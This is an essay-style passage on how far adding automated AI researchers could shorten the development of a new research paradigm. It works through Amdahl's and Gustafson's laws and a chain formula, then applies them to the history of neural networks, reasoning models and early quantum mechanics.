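# Serial depth and parallel breadth in automated AI research: how far more researchers can shorten the making of a new paradigm

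## The question, and the arithmetic of steps that must be done in order

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding from the results what to try next. If AI systems could do all of this, a laboratory could enlarge its research staff within days by running as many copies of a trained model as its available chips allow. The shift has begun in coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference (AI models writing code for its own work) had grown 100-fold in six months.

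It is much less clear what thousands of times more researchers would achieve. If research is mostly search, more researchers should find the next big idea sooner. But big ideas may develop through a chain of steps that each need the previous step's result, in which case extra researchers can do little about step five until step four is finished. The serial depth of the work is the number of steps in the longest such chain. Its parallel breadth is the number of useful, different pieces of work that researchers can do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that forecasts of an explosion in AI progress depend on how well research can be divided into parallel work, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure this.

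### Paradigms and maturity

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present sense in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used it for the theories, instruments, techniques and values that a scientific community shares, and more narrowly for exemplars, the achievements that its members take as models. Scientists use an exemplar to find new puzzles, work out how to solve them, and judge the solutions. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is a paradigm in this sense.

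A paradigm is mature once it outperforms its rivals on the problems its founders designed it to solve and other people can routinely build on it. This can happen long after the paradigm is first proposed, and more researchers might shorten that interval. (Kuhn used "mature science" for a field that has agreed on a paradigm, which is a different milestone.) His account suggests that newcomers are more useful once a field has an accepted exemplar, because they can divide a stock of similar puzzles among themselves. Before a field reaches agreement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, its competing schools spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals and have little opportunity for collective progress, so newcomers may only add to the argument.

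### Copies, speed and quality

Automation could supply research with more researchers, faster ones or better ones, and the effects differ. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland separate these effects by imagining a company that runs 200,000 copies of its AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast as a person. They attribute a factor of three in that speed to AI systems working around the clock.

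Running more AI researchers and running them faster both use the same chips. In that scenario, the computing power behind 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed could instead run about 10 million at human speed, or somewhat more, since slower running is more efficient. A laboratory would therefore have to choose between more researchers and faster ones, and the better choice depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

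Researchers' quality is harder to measure than their number. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, treats quality as a separate factor, because a researcher with better taste in experiments makes more progress with each unit of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a growth model. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers and so act like population growth, while capability gains raise the limit on what the research workforce can do without making it larger.

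### Work, critical path and Amdahl's law

Suppose a project consists of many tasks, some of which need the results of others. Its work, W, is the time one worker would take to do everything. Its critical path, C, is the time taken by the slowest chain of dependent tasks. N workers cannot finish sooner than W/N, and no number of workers can finish sooner than C. If nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start, N workers need at most C + (W − C)/N. A project with 100 months of work and a critical path of 5 months would then take 100 workers between 5 and 5.95 months.

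The best-known version of this arithmetic comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was defending the single fast processor against enthusiasts for machines with many. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on data management, which looked sequential by nature. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, so the sequential part alone would hold the gain from parallel processing to between five and seven times. His paper contains no equations. Later writers, Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, among them, put the argument as a formula for the speed-up S:

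S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the fraction of the work that divides among N workers and 1 − p is the fraction that does not. If 95% of the work divides, 100 workers give a speed-up of 16.8, which is the 5.95 months of the example above. A thousand workers give 19.6, and no number of workers exceeds 20. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing goes to waste unless sequential processing becomes faster by nearly the same factor. Carried over to research, that is a case for faster researchers over more of them.

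Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, replied twenty-one years later in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). The paper reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors on three practical problems: stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The serial part of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group obtained 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. The speed-ups were higher because people with a bigger computer generally run bigger problems. They refine the grid or simulate more time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait, and nearly all the added work can be divided among the processors. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up against a single processor doing the same enlarged job is N + (1 − N) × s′, where N is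 the number of processors. With 100 processors and a serial share of 5%, the speed-up is about 95.

Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical and that the apparent conflict came from misreading both. The example supports this argument. A serial part that takes 5% of the time on the parallel machine would take only about 0.05% of the time one processor would need for the enlarged job. With that smaller fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95.

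Given more colleagues, scientists usually take on a wider programme, with more variants and more applications. Gustafson's law describes how much more they get done in the same number of years, but they do not finish the serial part any sooner. Amdahl's law is the relevant one for predicting when a particular paradigm will mature, because that job has a fixed size. An important exception is that a wider programme can also try many answers to the same open question at once, and then the date depends on how soon the first one succeeds.

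### Why a long chain is not enough

Amdahl's formula treats the duration of each serial step as fixed. In research, much of that time is usually spent on search, which doesn't take a fixed amount of time the way a computer's housekeeping does.

Suppose a step is a search for an idea that works, and each month of searching has the same chance of success however long the search has already lasted. Mathematicians call such a search memoryless. If one searcher needs a time m on average, the probability of still searching after a time t is e^(−t/m). The probability that n independent searchers are all still searching is the nth power of this, e^(−nt/m). Their combined search is therefore also memoryless, with mean time m/n, so a hundred searchers find the answer in a hundredth of the time on average.

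Suppose k such steps must be done in order, and as soon as one searcher succeeds, everybody learns the result and moves on to the next step. The whole chain then takes k × m/n. Ten steps of 36 months each would take one searcher 360 months and a hundred searchers 3.6 months. The speed-up is a hundredfold even though the steps must be done in order, so serial depth alone does not limit the speed-up from adding researchers.

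This result bears on the common argument that parallelism cannot compress the serial chain of insights in science. Liang uses this argument to explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to squeeze a century of biological progress into five to ten years rather than five to ten months. The limit in Liang's model comes from the further assumption that a human must settle every novel decision and spend some time on each; a serial chain alone would not impose it. Liang leaves aside AI systems that set their own goals, so the model has little bearing on fully automated research.

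The derivation rests on assumptions that often fail. One is that a step can end as soon as somebody gets lucky, but many steps, such as growing a crystal, collecting data with a particle detector or training a model, take time however lucky the researchers are. A step's minimum step time is the part of its duration that no number of additional researchers can remove. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would change that by letting them test in parallel. A minimum step time therefore depends on the state of technology, and a better instrument can shorten it.

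Steps that consist of thinking may also have a minimum duration. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion about AI alignment theory, discusses a claim by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that some theory seems to need one researcher to withdraw for several years in a row. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. If Soares is right, the search in such cases is far from memoryless, since the fifth year depends on what the same person understood in the fourth. Adding more copies of a researcher would not shorten those years, but a researcher who thought faster would need less time, whereas faster thinking does not shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

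### The loss from duplication

The derivation also assumes that the searchers are independent. If two teams try the same idea, the second adds almost nothing. Trammell points out that a second copy of a paper is worthless, which makes research very different from ordinary production, where a second copy of a robot is useful and doubling every input at least doubles the output.

Economists usually describe the loss from working in parallel with an exponent. If n researchers work at once, their joint effect is n^λ, where the parallel exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a hundred researchers count as a hundred. At 0.7 they count as about 25, at 0.5 as ten, and at 0.3 as four. λ = 0.5 is like a hundred teams pursuing only ten different ideas.

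AI copies could do better or worse than people on this count. They are easy to coordinate because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and logs. But copies of today's AI systems also tend to think much more alike than human colleagues do. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have needed longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train for diversity.

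λ also need not stay constant as a team grows. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. On those figures, a fivefold increase in staff and a later fiftyfold increase each contribute a factor of about three. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering, implies that beyond some point new staff could slow the work down. As Liang summarises it, adding people to a late project raises communication overhead with the square of their number. A positive λ cannot represent such a slowdown. Standard growth models keep λ constant however large n becomes, which Trammell considers implausible because he expects a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once.

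The best way to use a stock of chips also depends on the exponent λ. Suppose again that the chips can run either 10 million AI researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. The smaller, faster group does the search part of a step 50^(1 − λ) times as fast as the larger one. The two groups are equally fast if no effort is wasted (λ = 1), but the smaller group is about 7 times as fast if λ = 0.5.

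### The chain formula

Minimum step times and duplication fit into one expression. For a chain of steps, numbered by i, the expected time with n teams is

T(n) = Σ(sᵢ + wᵢ/n^λ)

where sᵢ is the minimum time of a step, wᵢ is the average time that one team would spend on its search, and the sum runs over all steps in the chain. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays put. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore the total time for one team divided by the sum of the minimum times.

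Consider a paradigm that needs ten steps, each with 1 month of unavoidable waiting and 35 months of search:

| Who does the research | Months to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 360 | 1 |
| 100 copies, λ = 1 | 13.5 | 26.7 |
| 100 copies, λ = 0.5 | 45 | 8 |
| 10,000 copies, λ = 0.5 | 13.5 | 26.7 |
| One team that searches ten times faster | 45 | 8 |
| Any number of copies, at most | 10 | 36 |

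When one team does everything, waiting for experiments takes up less than 3% of the time. With a hundred copies and no duplication, it takes up 10 of the 13.5 months. From there, ten times as many copies would save about three more months, while experiments that ran twice as fast would save five.

A hundred copies at λ = 0.5 finish at the same time as a single team that searches ten times faster, so we could not tell from the dates alone which of the two had done the work. Better thinking can also speed up the search, since a team with good judgement wastes less time on dead ends. Unlike extra copies or faster thinking, it can also reduce the number of steps. A researcher who sees how to reach the result in five steps instead of ten removes five of the waits, and the shortest possible time falls from ten months to five.

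The length of the chain also matters, because each additional step may bring its own wait. If the same 360 months consisted of twenty steps, each with 1 month of waiting and 17 of search, the ceiling would drop from 36-fold to 18-fold. The ceiling depends on the sum of the waits, so a single ten-month experiment limits the speedup as much as ten one-month experiments run in sequence.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software drive accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. First, training each new generation of AI could take months, which is a minimum step time and belongs under sᵢ. Second, the fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once. This affects the search term by lowering the effective λ, since researchers who cannot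 test their ideas contribute little.

A real field has several chains running side by side, and more researchers can change which of them is critical. Suppose the ten-step chain needs the product of a second chain before the paradigm is mature. The second chain has five steps, each with 6 months of waiting and 6 of search. With one team on each chain, the first takes 360 months and the second 60, so the second causes no delay. With a hundred copies on each and λ = 1, the first takes 13.5 months and the second 30.3, so the second becomes critical. The step that held up a discovery in the past is therefore not always the one that would hold it up under automation.

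Three quantities determine how much time additional researchers could have saved in the making of any past paradigm: the number of steps in its longest chain, the minimum time of each step, and the share of effort that went into duplicated work. From the historical record, one can trace the chain by asking which earlier results a discovery actually used, and estimate minimum step times from how long the apparatus took to build and the experiments took to run. When several groups found the same thing independently, some of their effort was duplicated, and the result was by then within many people's reach. The gap between two discoveries is poor evidence by itself. Twenty years may separate them because the second depended on something that took twenty years, because only a few people were looking, because the machines were too slow, or because hardly anyone had taken up the first.

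## Neural networks, 1943 to 2017

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by their weights, adds the results and passes on a function of the total. Most networks have their units in layers, each of which feeds the next. Training means changing the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The first mathematical description of a neural network appeared in 1943, 74 years before the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models. For part of that time the field lacked a result that the next step needed, and for much of the rest it lacked fast enough computers or had ideas that hardly anyone used.

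### What each step needed

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that outputs 1 if its inputs exceed a threshold and 0 otherwise. They showed that networks of these units can compute formulas of propositional logic, though the networks did not learn. Their work depended on formal logic and on the physiologists' view that a nerve cell either fires or does not.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) kept the threshold unit and added a rule for learning the weights from mistakes. His Mark I, a room-sized machine, took its images from a 20 × 20 grid of photocells, according to the online history *Backstory of Backpropagation*. Rosenblatt proved that his rule finds suitable weights whenever a single layer can do the task. The rule requires the right output for every unit it trains, but nobody knows in advance what a unit in the middle of a network should output.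 So he usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the last.

Backpropagation solved that problem. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight in each layer contributed. It needs layered networks and units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no slope to follow. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 Finnish master's thesis, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it independently for his 1974 Harvard thesis.

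*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that middle layers trained this way learn useful features by themselves. One network, with six inputs and just two units in the middle, learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical, which no single-layer network can do. Another learned 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then completed the other four correctly.

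A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) traces the layout to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979. The 1989 network therefore needed little beyond Fukushima's layout and backpropagation.

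Long short-term memory (LSTM), published in 1997, is a recurrent network for sequences such as speech. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at every step, so backpropagation has to trace the error through all those steps. Sepp Hochreiter found in his 1991 thesis that the error signal either shrinks rapidly or grows out of bounds. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed LSTM with memory cells that carry the signal back unchanged. Their design required both backpropagation and Hochreiter's diagnosis.

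In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a photograph-classification contest with AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights. They used two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips sold mainly for video games, to train it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li invented ImageNet in 2006, according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution will continue*. The network's basic design dated from 1989, and the main changes since then were the chips and the photographs.

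Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention into machine translation in 2014. Earlier recurrent translation networks encoded each sentence as one list of numbers and lost detail in long ones. Attention lets the network weight every word of the original by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Three years later a Google team removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, every word attends to every other word at the same time, which suits GPUs. The design also needed residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer, which had become standard in image networks in 2015.

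### Where the 74 years went

The table below divides each gap among four causes of delay. The division is a matter of judgement, and several entries could be a decade higher or lower.

| Gap | Years | Missing result | Missing hardware or data | Known idea not taken up | Slow experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1958, to the perceptron | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958–1970, to backpropagation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
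| 1970–1986, to its use in networks | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1986–1989, to convolutional networks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1989–1997, to LSTM | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1997–2012, to AlexNet | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 2012–2014, to attention | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014–2017, to the transformer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 33 | 22 | 19 | 0 |

In 1943 almost nobody could have tested a learning network. Schmidhuber dates the first computer that stored both program and data in electronic memory to 1948, and researchers only gained regular access to such machines during the 1950s. This is why ten of the first fifteen years are attributed to hardware.

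Between 1958 and 1970 the field had no efficient general way to train a network's middle layers, though counting all twelve years as a missing result probably overstates the gap. Henry Kelley had a precursor of backpropagation in control theory by 1960, and Schmidhuber points to two other methods for training networks of several layers. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa grew and trained networks one layer at a time from 1965, and Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all layers together by gradient descent in 1967.

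The sixteen years after 1970 are the hardest part of the delay to attribute to a cause. Schmidhuber stresses that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, but the 1986 demonstration did not have to wait for cheaper hardware, because the calculations that convinced people were tiny. The symmetry network had 17 adjustable numbers, and its training took 1,425 passes through 64 patterns, or 91,200 presentations. At roughly a hundred arithmetic operations per presentation, that is about nine million operations, which a large computer of 1970 could have finished in seconds. Cheap desktop machines no doubt made people more willing to try things. As for why so few took the method up, Werbos recalls in Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021) that Harvard faculty did not believe it would work, and Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* mentions cuts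 in government funding.

Hardware and data held back progress for twelve years after 1997, until Li's group presented ImageNet in 2009. From then on, a team with a few GPUs could have built something like AlexNet, and Schmidhuber's group nearly did. In 2010 it trained deep networks on GPUs with plain backpropagation, and its convolutional network then won four image contests before AlexNet's victory.

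The table attributes no years to slow experiments. LeCun's network trained in three days, AlexNet in less than a week, and the larger of the two original transformers in three and a half days. If an experiment would have taken centuries on the computers of its time, the table attributes the delay to missing hardware. Counting such delays as slow experiments would move most of the 22 years out of the hardware category, but extra researchers could still do little about them.

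### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that hardware explains most of the delay. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She calls the period when deep learning was losing this lottery "the lost decades".

Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications can run in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) runs instructions more or less one at a time and fetches data through a single channel to memory. GPUs carry out many simple operations at once, because drawing video game graphics requires it. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

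The available software also suited rival approaches better than neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, languages suited to programs made of logical rules. Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for neural networks before Matlab in 1992, and no good set of tools before the 2000s. Researchers could write the missing software themselves, as LeCun's group did when it built its own network simulator in Lisp. Extra researchers could therefore have shortened the delay caused by missing software, which is much less true of the delay caused by missing chips.

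Hooker overstates her case when she writes that CPUs made it impossible to train networks with several layers. LeCun's network had four layers and ran on a workstation, and Ivakhnenko described one with eight in 1971. But people could not use those machines to train networks large enough to beat other methods on photographs or speech. So her argument explains the years between 1997 and 2009 well and those between 1970 and 1986 poorly. Unlike Schmidhuber, she dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, which makes the wait for GPUs look like four decades.

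A field can also move faster when its methods suit the available hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes this point about AlexNet, after which researchers concentrated on approaches that GPUs already ran well. This may partly explain why attention and the transformer followed within five years. When researchers all use the same fast hardware and similar networks, they can test new ideas quickly, though they may also overlook ideas that the hardware runs badly.

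### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022, the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit network to examine how much of the progress after 1989 came from ideas and how much from data and machines. The original had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable weights, and it classified greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on 2,007 others. Training took 23 passes through the examples, which lasted three days on a Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

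His copy misread 82 of the test digits, against 102 for the original. The match is only approximate, because the original images seem to be lost and he had to shrink digits from a later collection. He then added modern methods one after another, keeping each change as he made the next:

| Version of the network | Test digits misread | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern formula for scoring errors | 87 | 4.38% |
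| Modern rule for adjusting weights | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for a negative total and passes a positive total on unchanged. Karpathy also tried the 1989 methods on about seven times as many examples, which removed 28 errors and left 54. The modern methods alone removed 50 errors, and combining them with the extra examples removed 58, leaving 24.

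None of these changes needed a new machine. The improved network took almost four times as long to train, so a run on the 1989 workstation would have lasted nearly twelve days. A hundred workstations could have completed about 250 such runs in a month. Schmidhuber dates one of these ideas, rectified linear units, to 1969 and finds a forerunner of another, dropout, in 1990. A much larger research community could plausibly have found most of these improvements within a few years of 1989.

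There are two reasons to discount this a little. Karpathy already knew which methods had worked, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that did not. He also appears to have judged every change on the same 2,007 test digits, which tends to make the final figure look better than it should.

Karpathy soon ran out of easy gains. Other modern ideas, including a miniature transformer, brought no substantial improvement at this size, since some methods help only in far larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to get any further. He estimated that today's image networks have about a million times as many weights as LeCun's, and that the largest image collections hold about 100 million times as much pixel data.

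### The longest chain

The length of the longest chain depends on what counts as a dependency. Under a loose rule, a step depends on an earlier one if it contains that step or addresses a problem people saw only because of it. This gives a chain of nine steps: the threshold unit, the perceptron, backpropagation, the demonstration that middle layers learn, Hochreiter's diagnosis, LSTM, recurrent translation, attention and the transformer. Under a strict rule, an earlier step counts only if the finished product contains it. The transformer contains trainable weighted units, backpropagation and attention, so the strict chain has four steps, counting the transformer itself. It excludes LSTM because the transformer has no recurrence.

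On the loose rule, the chain explains about 30 of the 74 years: the 33 years of missing results, less three for convolutional networks, which no later step in the chain contains. Removing LSTM as well leaves 22 years, and if control theorists effectively had backpropagation by 1960, the total drops by another ten, to 12. On the other hand, one could argue that the 1986 demonstration was a new result rather than late uptake of an old one, which would add 16 years to the loose total and bring it to 46. The chain therefore explains between about a sixth and three-fifths of the period, and 30 years seems a reasonable central figure.

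Most of those 30 years went on search. Suppose each of the nine steps needed at least six months for working out the idea, programming it, testing it and absorbing the result. This is a guess, but the training runs themselves took days. These minimum times would add up to 4.5 years, leaving 25.5 for search. With a hundred times as many teams and a parallel exponent λ of 0.5, the search would shrink to about 2.6 years and the whole chain to about seven.

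The transformer also depended on a second chain, the improvement of computers, which would soon have become critical if the first had been sped up. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb is that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. The smaller of the original transformers trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs in 2017. By that rule, equally expensive equipment would have needed 50 days in 2007, about 500 days in 2002 and nearly 14 years in 1997. Faster work on ideas alone could perhaps have brought the transformer forward by ten or fifteen years, but not to 1950. People could have trained a miniature version earlier, but it would probably not have outperformed its rivals, as a mature paradigm must.

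### Can we read dependencies off a history?

All of this assumes that the historical record shows which steps depended on which, but the record can easily mislead. Schmidhuber recounts that before 2010, many researchers believed a network with many layers had to be trained on unlabelled data before backpropagation could work. Hinton and others had used such pretraining to revive interest in deep networks in 2006. A dependency graph drawn in 2009 would have included it as an essential step. In 2010, Schmidhuber's group showed that plain backpropagation on GPUs does well without it.

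Residual connections are another example of an idea that may not have depended on the work that led to its use in the transformer. They reached the transformer through the image networks of 2015, which Schmidhuber derives from LSTM, published in 1997. But according to *Backstory of Backpropagation*, Rosenblatt's 1962 book already contains a diagram of them. Schmidhuber also claims that he published a simplified form of the transformer in 1991, 23 years before attention entered translation. He acknowledges that writing the history of a field he helped to shape may look like a conflict of interest, and many would dispute how close his 1991 design comes. If he is even partly right, though, researchers could have arrived at attention without the long route through recurrent translation.

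A history of successes also omits approaches that failed or that nobody tried. There may have been a shorter route to something as good as the transformer, in which case the chain above is longer than necessary. Failed approaches took up researchers' time but don't appear in the graph, so the record understates how much of the work was parallel search. Hooker discusses capsule networks, a type of image network that Hinton's group proposed in 2017. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs, which manufacturers have tuned for the multiplications that ordinary networks need. It is hard to tell whether capsule networks were a worse idea or only lacked suitable hardware.

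The repeated discovery of backpropagation is also ambiguous. *Backstory of Backpropagation* dates it to Linnainmaa in 1970, Werbos in 1971 and David Rumelhart in 1982. Rumelhart and colleagues add that David Parker and LeCun had found variants independently. Five discoveries in about fifteen years could mean that more researchers would only have duplicated the work, or that the method did not depend on any one of these people and a larger field would have found it sooner.

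Both readings seem right, for different periods. Before the first discovery, more searchers should shorten the wait. After it, a rediscovery helps only if it reaches people the earlier ones missed. Rumelhart's version did reach them, and the field changed within a few years, so for most of that time the field was short of readers, not discoverers. AI researchers that shared everything they found might avoid such delays altogether, provided some of them recognised which findings mattered.

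### A thousand extra researchers in 1970

If a thousand extra researchers had joined the study of neural networks in 1970, with the computers of the time, they could have applied Linnainmaa's method to networks at once. The tests of 1986 would have taken seconds or minutes of computing. The researchers could also have made Hochreiter's diagnosis and designed LSTM, because both required mathematics and small experiments.

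Even LeCun's digit network could have been trained in 1970. During training, the network was shown an image 167,693 times. Each time, the forward pass took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, and the backward pass took roughly twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about 64 billion operations. A large computer of the time that managed three million operations a second would have needed about six hours. The researchers would first have had to scan and label several thousand digits, but a thousand people could have done that in a day.

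By the same calculation, training AlexNet, with its 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, would have taken roughly 5,000 years on the same computer. A thousand such computers would still have needed five years, even if they split the work without any loss, and each one cost millions of dollars. Nobody had a million digital photographs or anywhere to store them.

A thousand specialists in neural networks also could not have done much to speed up the development of chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, at recent prices, to develop. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, there were 21 doublings between 1970 and 2012. Building factories and testing each process take a minimum amount of time, and each generation of chips depends on lessons from the one before. The specialists could, however, have prepared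 for machines that did not exist yet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language processing, recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it becomes widely available. In 1970 that would have meant working out convolutional networks, LSTM and perhaps attention on paper some decades early.

The effect of the thousand newcomers also depends on what they would have worked on. Hooker notes that most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s concerned symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules. If the newcomers had divided their time as the rest of the field did, few would have worked on neural networks.

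Additional researchers might have shared their colleagues' blind spots. *Backstory of Backpropagation* lists possible reasons why no researcher of Rosenblatt's generation found the method. It ranks bad luck as the most likely, followed by the general belief that real neurons produce only zeros and ones. If the reason was bad luck, ten times as many researchers would probably have found backpropagation in the early 1960s. But they would have missed it too if they all held that belief, and a single researcher who doubted the belief would have helped more than all of them.

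### Reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

More recent developments have come much faster. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked solutions in the prompt lead a large enough model to write out its own steps and solve more problems. Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions, using those that had led to correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method.

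OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. DeepSeek took a model with no special training in reasoning and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, which raised its score in the same competition from 15.6% to 71%. The o1 model appeared 32 months after Wei's prompts, and DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after o1.

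For one thing, the chain was short. The transformer, large pre-trained models and the basic form of reinforcement learning that these systems use already existed. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, had published that form of reinforcement learning in 1992. Collections of mathematics problems with known answers were easy to find. Researchers still had to see that models can usefully write out their reasoning, train them on reasoning that succeeds, and do this on a large scale. These three steps took 32 months, which is not obviously faster than the path from attention to the transformer, since that took about as long.

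Computing mattered at least as much. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for the experimental version took just over eight days on 512 chips, but it started from a base model that had taken nearly two months to train on 2,048. When DeepSeek applied similar training to a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, it reached only 47% in the competition. The base models differed in more than size, so the comparison only suggests that the method needed a strong model to start from. If so, Williams's algorithm could not have worked this well until such models existed, about thirty years later, much as convolutional networks needed GPUs.

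The effect of having more researchers is harder to find. There were certainly more of them, and Hooker notes that the number of machine-learning papers had grown exponentially for thirty years. Several companies were pursuing the same idea at once, and some of their work was probably duplicated, since Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar reasoning model in the same week as R1. The four months between o1 and R1 are also an unreliable measure of research speed, because DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, and o1 then showed that the approach would work.

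The shorter chain and the larger computers therefore explain more of the speed than the extra people do, although all three changed together and we cannot separate their effects from the dates alone. Reasoning models also extended a mature paradigm, starting with the transformer, GPUs and training software that had taken most of the previous 74 years to put in place.

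## Quantum mechanics, 1900 to 1927

Quantum mechanics is the physics of atoms, electrons and light. It allows an atom only certain energies, and it gives the probabilities of events instead of predicting each one. *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (Küçük, 2025) follows its development from 1900 to 1927. The theorists who built it worked mostly with pen and paper, so a lack of fast computers, which held back neural networks, cannot explain why it took 27 years. But a missing measurement or idea could still delay them, and so could leaving a good idea unused, as happened with backpropagation.

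### The chain of ideas

Hot bodies glow, and in the 1890s physicists measured how the glow divides among wavelengths. Wilhelm Wien's formula fitted the short wavelengths but failed at long ones. As M. A. El'yashevich recounts in *From the origin of quantum concepts to the establishment of quantum mechanics* (1977), Max Planck presented a formula that fitted both in October 1900. Eight weeks later he had a derivation. It assumed that the glowing material holds energy only in multiples of hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant of nature. (Most historians now argue that Planck did not really quantize anything that year, according to Physics Today's *Demythologizing quantum history* (2025).)

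In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light itself comes in packets of energy hν, called light quanta. He showed that the entropy of low-density radiation depends on its volume just as the entropy of a gas of separate particles does. His argument started from Wien's older formula and did not use Planck's constant, so it may not have needed Planck's result.

Niels Bohr's atom of 1913 combined quanta with the atomic nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford had proposed in 1911. An electron in Bohr's atom can occupy only certain states. When it jumps from energy E₁ to a lower energy E₂, it emits light of frequency ν, with hν = E₁ − E₂. Earlier theorists had assumed that the light has the same frequency as the electron's motion, but Bohr dropped this assumption. Arnold Sommerfeld then extended the rules to more complicated orbits, but the theory still gave wrong results for helium, which has only two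 electrons.

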